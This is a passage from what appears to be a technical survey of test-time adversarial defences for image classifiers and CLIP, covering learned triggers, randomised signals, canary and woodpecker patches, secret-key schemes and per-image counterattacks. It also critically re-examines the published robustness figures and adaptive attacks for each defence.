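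On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the learned trigger gave 60.97% accuracy in the same test, compared with 46.01% for adversarial training. But a network with no defence kept 52.27%, so the transferred attacks were too weak there for these results to be strong evidence of robustness.

If the trigger τ is no larger than the perturbation budget, an attacker who knows it can cancel it by submitting x − τ instead of the image x. The defender then adds τ, and the network receives the plain image, which it classifies at about chance. Yu and colleagues used this attack on a trigger of 8/255 to demonstrate the fast path. Flipping the sign of the perturbation at a small share of the pixels made the attack harmless, so this particular attack requires accurate knowledge of the trigger.

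A budget of 8/255 is too small to cancel the learned trigger τ, whose root-mean-square size for the ResNet-18 is about 39/255. The attacker would instead run PGD on f(x + δ + τ), a test that Yu and colleagues do not report. Since the network never trained on attacked images, there is little reason to expect it to do much better than an ordinary network, whose accuracy PGD reduces to about zero.

Keeping the trigger secret would not help for long if the weights leaked. Under the same linear analysis, Yu and colleagues derive

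τ = −ε_t · sign( average input gradient on plain images ).

An attacker who has the weights and some labelled pictures can use this formula to estimate the trigger. They can then refine the estimate by gradient descent, as a defender does to learn a visual prompt, and track their progress by the network's accuracy, which rises from chance towards 92%.

### Drawing one of ten booster signals

A random choice for each image is a better secret than a fixed signal, because an attacker who knows all the options still doesn't know which will be used next. Lee and colleagues tried this with their border signal, generating ten signals and picking one at random for each classification.

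| Training method | AutoAttack, one signal | AutoAttack, random choice of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.32% | 54.90% |
| TRADES | 52.80% | 54.17% |
| MART | 53.95% | 55.37% |
| GAIRAT | 42.11% | 43.56% |
| FAT | 47.75% | 49.31% |
| HAT | 54.55% | 55.98% |

Five of the six gains are between 1.4 and 1.6 points. The sixth, for standard training, is 2.6 points, but it is calculated from a single-signal figure that Lee and colleagues report as 54.32% elsewhere. Using 54.32% would reduce the gain to 0.6 points.

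Random choice can produce a real gain. Let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the classifier is right about an attacked image with signal i, and 0 if it is wrong. The best attack on the random classifier leaves an accuracy of

minimum over δ of [ (c₁(δ) + … + c₁₀(δ)) / 10 ],

which is never below the average of the ten separate minima, because one δ has to serve all ten signals at once. If the same δ fools the classifier with every signal, random choice gains nothing. If each signal needs its own δ, the attacker succeeds only one time in ten.

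Lee and colleagues do not say whether their attack averaged over the draw, so it is unclear which case applies here. If the attack used one signal and the classifier then made a new draw, nine out of ten tests measured only how well the examples transfer between signals. AutoAttack can also go wrong more simply, by recording a success when the classifier errs on one draw, even though the final count may use a different draw on which the classifier is right.

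A proper test would be easy because, with only ten signals, the attacker can average the gradient over all of them at every step. This takes ten times as much computation as an attack on one signal and involves no sampling error. Until someone runs this test, the extra 1.4 to 2.6 points could come from either a stronger defence or a weaker attack.

Choosing the signal at random also protects less when the attacker can try again. If an adversarial example works against one in ten of the randomly chosen signals, an attacker who submits it 20 times, with a new signal chosen each time, has an 88% chance of at least one success.

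### Canaries and woodpeckers

The most thorough tests of randomly chosen signals come from object detection. A detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class and a score. In a patch attack, the attacker can change only a small area of the picture, but can change the pixels there by any amount. For example, a person might carry a printed pattern that hides them from the detector.

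*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of learned patch that the defender pastes into the picture. A canary is an object, such as a zebra, that the detector finds in normal pictures but misses near an attack. A woodpecker is a pattern that lets the detector find a person whom the attack had hidden.

Both patches train on pairs of pictures, with and without an attack, for a detector whose weights stay fixed. Let D be the detection loss, which is low when the detector gets an object's box, class and score right. The two objectives are

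canary: minimise 2 · D(canary, clean picture) − D(canary, attacked picture),

woodpecker: minimise D(people, clean picture) + D(people, attacked picture).

The minus sign makes the canary fragile, and the weight of 2 keeps it from also disappearing in clean pictures. The woodpecker's objective resembles those of the other defensive signals, since it rewards correct output with and without an attack.

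The defender first runs the detector on the picture and looks for boxes with suspiciously low scores. In YOLOv8, a widely used detector, a box counts as a detection if it scores at least 0.25. An attack usually lowers the score below this threshold but not to zero, so Feng and colleagues treat low-scoring boxes above 0.05 as possible hidden people. They paste a patch on or beside each such box and run the detector again. If the canary is missing or a new person appears, the defender raises an alarm. If the first run finds no suspicious boxes, the picture passes without a second run.

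The system detects attacks but does not correct the detector's answer. When there is no alarm, it returns the result for the original picture, so the patches can reduce the detector's accuracy only through false alarms. The canary raised a false alarm on 4.9% of clean pictures, the woodpecker on 1.4%, and the two together on 5.5%. Over all the attacks not designed around the defence, the combination scored 0.964 out of 1 on F1, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

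Feng and colleagues also ran one of the controls that studies of border signals lack. In one example picture, the woodpecker made a hidden person detectable again, but blank, black, grey and noise blocks did not. In another, the woodpecker worked without touching the attacker's patch. Its learned content therefore matters, at least in these examples.

In the defence-aware tests, the attacker knows the algorithm and has every defensive patch. The attacker optimises an attack to hide the person while keeping the canary visible, or while the woodpecker is present, and averages over random changes such as shifts in position. The tests target YOLOv8 and use 488 pictures. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also attacked the universal defensive frame, a border signal for person detection that Lee, Yu and Ro developed with a colleague before the booster signal.

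| Defence | Pictures where the attack got through | Attack time |
|---|---|---|
| One canary, fixed place | 338 (69%) | 381 hours |
| One of three canaries, left or right at random | 0 | 906 hours |
| One woodpecker, fixed place | 228 (47%) | 333 hours |
| Woodpecker, left or right at random | 0 | 434 hours |
| Universal defensive frame | 357 (73%) | 105 hours |

All three fixed signals did badly against an attacker who knew them, which is direct evidence on the central weakness of a fixed signal.

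The zeros should be interpreted with caution, because an attacker who ignores the random choice should still succeed sometimes. If the attacker reuses the 228 attacks that beat the woodpecker on the left, and the defender picks left half the time, about 114 should succeed. Similarly, about 56 of the 338 attacks on the giraffe canary should succeed when the defender picks among six combinations of animal and side.

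An attacker with these options can't do worse than that, so zero is not the success rate of the best single attempt. Most likely, Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it evaded every combination, since that is how they describe the attacker's task. In that case, the experiment shows that no attack they found was reliable, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once may still have a good chance. The other possibility is that the optimisation failed on the harder objective.

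Attackers can also try to push the suspicious box's score below 0.05, so that the defender never pastes a patch. In 40 pictures, this required enlarging the average attack patch from 11,275 to 53,913 pixels, about the size of the person it was meant to hide. The low threshold therefore makes this attack harder even if the defender keeps nothing secret.

### Secret keys and learned signals

Another line of work uses a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but lacks the key. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) uses the key to shuffle the pixels within each block of the image, in both training and testing. A block of n pixels has n! possible orders, so a 16-pixel block allows about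 21 trillion keys. The paper tests the defence against an attacker who guesses a key, shuffles the image with it, runs PGD and reverses the shuffle.

A large number of possible keys makes the right one hard to find, but an attacker doesn't need to find it if they have an example that works under it. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence, and proposes a new defence that uses several keys.

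Learned signals only partly meet the two conditions for a good secret. Robustness Tokens are easy to replace, since training a new set takes about 200 steps. Replacing the key in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) is harder because it requires retraining the network. A new trigger or booster signal also requires retraining. But when a secret is made by a public procedure, an attacker can use that procedure to produce likely substitutes just as easily, whereas a random key gives the attacker no such starting point.

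Learned signals probably fail the second condition, that queries must reveal nothing about the signal. Ten tokens for DINOv2-L consist of 10,240 numbers, and a classifier that returns probabilities for a thousand classes reveals more numbers than that in 11 queries. An attacker who knows the rest of the network could search for tokens that reproduce those probabilities, and the method does nothing to prevent this. However, the search might get stuck, and a product that returns only the top label reveals far less.

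Query attacks don't need to recover the secret. Square Attack, for example, uses the classifier's scores after the signal is added, so those scores already include the signal's effect. The block-wise method excludes these attacks from its threat model by assuming that the attacker never sees an output made with the correct key. A public service can't meet that assumption because it gives such outputs to every user.

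*Sitatapatra* (2019) has the more modest goal of stopping adversarial examples found on one device from working on devices with different keys. It builds these keys into the network's layers. It accepts that someone with access to one protected device can still find adversarial examples for that device by watching its inputs and outputs. According to the paper, giving each cheap mass-market device its own key is impractical.

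Robustness Tokens might suit this goal, since it would be practical for a developer to train a separate set for each customer. This would work only if adversarial examples made for one set transfer poorly to others, and they may transfer well because all sets would share the same public weights. A simple test would be to train two sets from different random starting values, run PGD with the first in place, and measure accuracy on the resulting images with the second.

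## Signals computed separately for each image

Some defences compute a new signal b(x) for each image x instead of fixing one in advance, so the classifier becomes f(x + b(x)). A short optimisation on the image produces b(x), which can therefore adapt to that image, unlike a shared signal. However, the defender does not know the image's true class or whether it has been attacked, and so has to choose the signal's direction using the network's response to the image.

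### Pushing towards the current prediction

An attack usually lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, therefore try to raise it again. Their anti-adversary layer classifies the picture once, treats the predicted class ŷ as if it were the true one, and repeats

γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γₖ), ŷ)),

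starting from γ₀ = 0. This is PGD with the sign reversed and no projection. The default is two steps with α = 0.15, so the layer can move a pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times an attacker's budget of 8/255. K steps take K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes per picture, and the method needs no training.

Putting the layer in front of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by about 19 points on average. The most robust network's accuracy rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, with no change in clean accuracy.

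Yet the layer hardly ever changes a decision. It pushes the picture further into the class already predicted, even when the attack has made that prediction wrong. In the one-pixel classifier, a fixed signal could move a badly placed threshold, but this layer would leave it where it was.

Alfarra and colleagues concede that every adversarial example for the plain network also fools the defended one. They conclude that the plain network's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended network's, but their premise makes it an upper bound. AutoAttack reduced the plain network's accuracy to 60.53%, so the defended network's true robust accuracy is at most 60.53%, not 79.21%.

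The apparent gain probably comes from misleading gradients. The attack uses the gradient at x + γ, which is well inside the predicted class and far from the decision boundary. The loss there is nearly flat, and the gradient's direction may differ from the one that matters near the boundary.

Alfarra and colleagues consider the case where the attacker knows about the layer to be the least realistic, because many public services reveal only their outputs. Against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from 10,000 queries, the layer raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7%. But NES needs the classifier's scores, which the layer distorts, and an attacker can instead use a method that needs only the labels.

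### Nine defences tested again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, ran RayS, a label-only attack, on the anti-adversary layer. Accuracy under the attack was 66.6% both with and without the layer. They also tested eight other defences that optimise either the image or the network's internal values for each input. All results are for CIFAR-10, at 2/255 for activation control and 8/255 for the rest.

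| Defence | Strongest attack | Reported | Retested | Same network, no defence | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | APGD transferred from the plain network | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Activation control | APGD, BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | APGD, BPDA, averaging | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
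| Self-supervised purification | APGD, BPDA | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Discriminator-guided correction | APGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | APGD, BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | APGD, BPDA, averaging | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | APGD, averaging | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the five defences that ran on an already robust network improved it, and four made it worse by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The largest real gain came from score-based purification, in which a generative model removes noise from the picture. It raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%, but an adversarially trained network does better with a small fraction of the computation at inference.

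Several of the original tests attacked the defended network with AutoAttack examples computed on the plain one. By default, AutoAttack returns the unmodified picture when it fails. It often fails on a robust network, so many of the "attacked" pictures were clean. For the neural ODE layer, which processes the features by solving a differential equation, accuracy was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack examples. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD to maximise the loss on every picture, including those where it could not fool the plain network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

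The other attacks had to be tailored to each defence. Activation control adds an optimised offset to the output of each layer, and its inventors thought an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues ran the optimisation, treated the resulting offsets as constants, and took the gradient of the final forward pass. This approximation cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 34.5% to 9.5%.

Hedge Defense takes 20 steps to change the input so that the loss summed over all classes rises, in the hope that wrong predictions will change more easily than right ones. The attack on it created adversarial examples against a five-step version, which takes less compute, and then used them against the full version. Self-supervised purification adjusts the image until two altered copies of it give similar outputs. The attack on this defense averaged the gradients over the intermediate images.

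The computation also limits how well anyone can test these defences. Contrastive purification processes images in batches of 512, but Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 to fit the test on one graphics processor, and the smaller batch size may have weakened the defence. They ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the added computation.

### Pushing away from the current features

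More recent work applies the idea to CLIP, where a defence that needs no training is attractive because users can name new classes at any time. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, push in the opposite direction from Alfarra and colleagues. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) moves the picture away from its current features h(x), on the assumption that an attack has put them in the wrong place:

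b(x) = the δ that maximises ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

Doing this to a clean picture could ruin it, so TTC first adds random noise n and measures

τ = ‖h(x + n) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

Xing and colleagues found that small noise changes the features of attacked images unusually little, which they call false stability. Their defense, test-time counterattack (TTC), measures the relative change in an image's features when noise is added, τ. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC adds only the noise. Otherwise it runs two PGD steps and adds a weighted average of the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with about 87% of the weight on the last.

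Across 16 data sets, TTC raised average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%, but Xing and colleagues increased the counterattack to five steps for this stronger attack, and a real defender would not know which attack to expect. The five-step version also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%.

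The attacker in these tests knows CLIP's weights but not the counterattack. Xing and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack, which replaces the counterattack with a one-step approximation and passes gradients through that approximation. They report no results for the adaptive attack.

*ATAC* (2025), which presents another per-image defence for CLIP, tests two adaptive attacks on TTC at 4/255. One searches for images whose features the counterattack cannot move far. The other raises both the classification loss and the distance between the features before and after the counterattack, presumably so that τ exceeds the threshold and TTC never starts. Both TTC and the paper's own defence lost most of their robustness, although the paper's defence kept significantly more.

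### Several views of one picture

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) attributes TTC's weakness to its reliance on a single corrupted image and an unreliable test for corruption. The paper's method, MAC, makes a second view by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling the image, sometimes adding blur, noise or a colour change. It runs a four-step counterattack of up to 8/255 on each view and averages the class scores.

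MAC also replaces τ with the distance d that a view's features move under another random alteration of this kind. It multiplies the counterattack by σ((d − 0.7)/0.01), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The weight rises from 0.12 at d = 0.68 to 0.88 at d = 0.72, so it works almost like an on/off switch, although Kim and Um call it soft weighting. MAC treats a large movement as the sign of an attack, whereas TTC treats a small one as the sign, and both tests can work because they use different alterations.

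The table gives averages over ten data sets at 4/255 for MAC, TTC and three other defences. TAPT and R-TPT tune prompts for each image, and MTA combines up to 127 altered views. DI is a form of PGD that randomly resizes the image during the attack so that the adversarial examples transfer better.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DI | Attack designed for MAC | Seconds per image |
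|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| TAPT | 60.4% | 12.3% | – | – | – | 3.57 |
| R-TPT | 59.3% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% | 6.73 |
| MTA | 60.1% | 25.8% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 29.8% | 6.68 |
| TTC | 56.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.08 |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 21.3% | 17.5% | 0.14 |

MAC's accuracy falls from 45.2% to 17.5% when the attack takes the defence into account. Kim and Um stress that this is still above TTC's 2.4%, but the attack was adapted only to MAC. The other defences were tested on adversarial examples made for MAC, so R-TPT's 36.2% does not show that R-TPT is the most robust of the group.

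The DI result is almost as damaging, because that attack needs no knowledge of MAC. Its examples apparently come from plain CLIP, like those of the PGD test, yet they cut MAC's accuracy to 21.3%. Much of MAC's success against PGD probably comes from moving the picture slightly, which disrupts perturbations fitted to exact pixel positions, and DI looks for perturbations that survive such changes. In the supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, removing the rotation, shift and rescaling lowers accuracy under PGD from 45.2% to 6.0%. This fits the explanation, but the removal may also have pushed d below the 0.7 threshold, which would have turned the counterattack off.

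The true figure may be even lower than 17.5%. The attack starts from only one random point and uses BPDA with the identity function in place of MAC. Croce and colleagues warn that this shortcut can be weak when a defence takes many steps. A stronger test would pass gradients through the counterattack or average them over its intermediate images, as in the attack on self-supervised purification.

All four defences tested with AutoAttack did better against it than against PGD, probably because AutoAttack stops as soon as it has fooled plain CLIP, so a small change to the image can undo the attack. The same result would be a warning sign if both attacks had targeted the defended classifier.

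### Tuning a prompt for every picture

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, compute prompt tokens instead of a pixel pattern. The tokens start from values learned by adversarial training on ImageNet. For each picture, TAPT makes 63 random crops and flips, keeps the most confident tenth of the 64 views, and takes one gradient step on

entropy of the average prediction + ½ · A_adv + ½ · A_clean.

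The entropy is low when the views agree confidently on a class. The alignment terms, A_adv and A_clean, measure how far the mean and variance of each layer's features are from stored values, which were computed with an adversarially trained prompt for A_adv and an ordinary prompt for A_clean. In one comparison, the starting prompt had 21.16% robust accuracy. The entropy term alone raised this to 38.25%, the two alignment terms without it to 28.74%, and all three together to 48.18%.

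TAPT then resets the tokens before the next picture. Resetting after every 32 pictures instead slightly raised robust accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on ten other data sets. Never resetting reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.92% to 0.48%. Wang and colleagues recommend resetting for every picture, because otherwise an attacker could use one picture to corrupt the signal for the next.

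The supplement to *TAPT* reports two adaptive attacks. The "defence-aware" attack uses random resizing to make its examples transfer better, and leaves an average accuracy of 50.1% on 11 data sets. The "white-box" attack optimises against both CLIP's classification loss and the alignment loss, and leaves an average accuracy of 46.3%.

Wang and colleagues say that the defence-aware attack performs about as well as ordinary PGD. Against the version of TAPT with separate image and text prompts, it did slightly worse on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, leaving 80.5% accuracy compared with 79.0% for PGD. It may not be a new attack, because the accuracies it left on Caltech101 and on flowers, 80.5% and 51.1%, are identical to those in the main paper for the ordinary DI attack on that version.

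Again, an attacker who knows more does worse than one who knows less. This points to a poor attack, because the better-informed attacker could have submitted the plain attack's images. The search missed adversarial examples that are known to exist, and it probably missed others.

Wang and colleagues note that the white-box attack is effective but converges much more slowly. Slow convergence is a reason to run the attack for longer, but they instead describe a "strategic dilemma" for attackers, who face a robust classifier if they ignore the defence and have a weaker attack if they account for it.

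Neither attack, as described, includes the prompt-tuning step. An attacker could tune the prompt on the current image, treat the tuned tokens as constants, take the gradient and repeat, much as Croce and colleagues did with activation control. Until someone tries this, 46.3% is only a loose upper bound on TAPT's robustness. These figures also appear to be for a budget of 1/255. At 4/255, Kim and Um measured 12.3% on ten of the data sets under PGD.

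### Fixed and per-image signals compared

A per-image signal can in principle do more than a fixed one, because it can follow the gradient of the loss for each image instead of the average gradient over all images. But computing this gradient requires the true class, which the defender doesn't know. The defender has to use a substitute, such as the predicted class or the distance from the current features. The attacker can influence this substitute through δ, but can't influence a fixed signal.

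Fixed signals add much less running time at inference than signals computed for each image. The booster border added 11% to the running time, and C-AVP took 1.4 times as long as the network alone, while the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested took between 2 and 518 times as long. TTC also seems fast in Kim and Um's measurements, at 0.08 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP, but much of that time was probably spent on something other than running the network, because a full two-step counterattack needs about five forward and two backward passes. Timings also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues report that TAPT adds 0.1 to 0.17 seconds per image, far less than the 3.57 seconds that Kim and Um measured. However, the anti-adversary layer, TTC and MAC need no training, whereas a fixed signal has to be learned first.

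Fixed signals are also easier to test reliably, because ordinary PGD can usually attack the classifier and signal together. A per-image signal adds an often randomised optimisation to the classifier, and the evaluator has to choose how to approximate its gradient. High accuracy under attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a per-image signal than for a fixed one.

Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if it slows the attacker even more than the defender. Slowness alone leaves the ratio of the attacker's computing time to the defender's about the same, because an attack of 100 steps runs the defence about 100 times however long each run takes. To raise that ratio, the defence would have to force the attacker to take more steps or average over more random draws. By Wang and colleagues' timings, repeating TAPT's tuning at each of 100 attack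 steps would add at most about 17 seconds per image.
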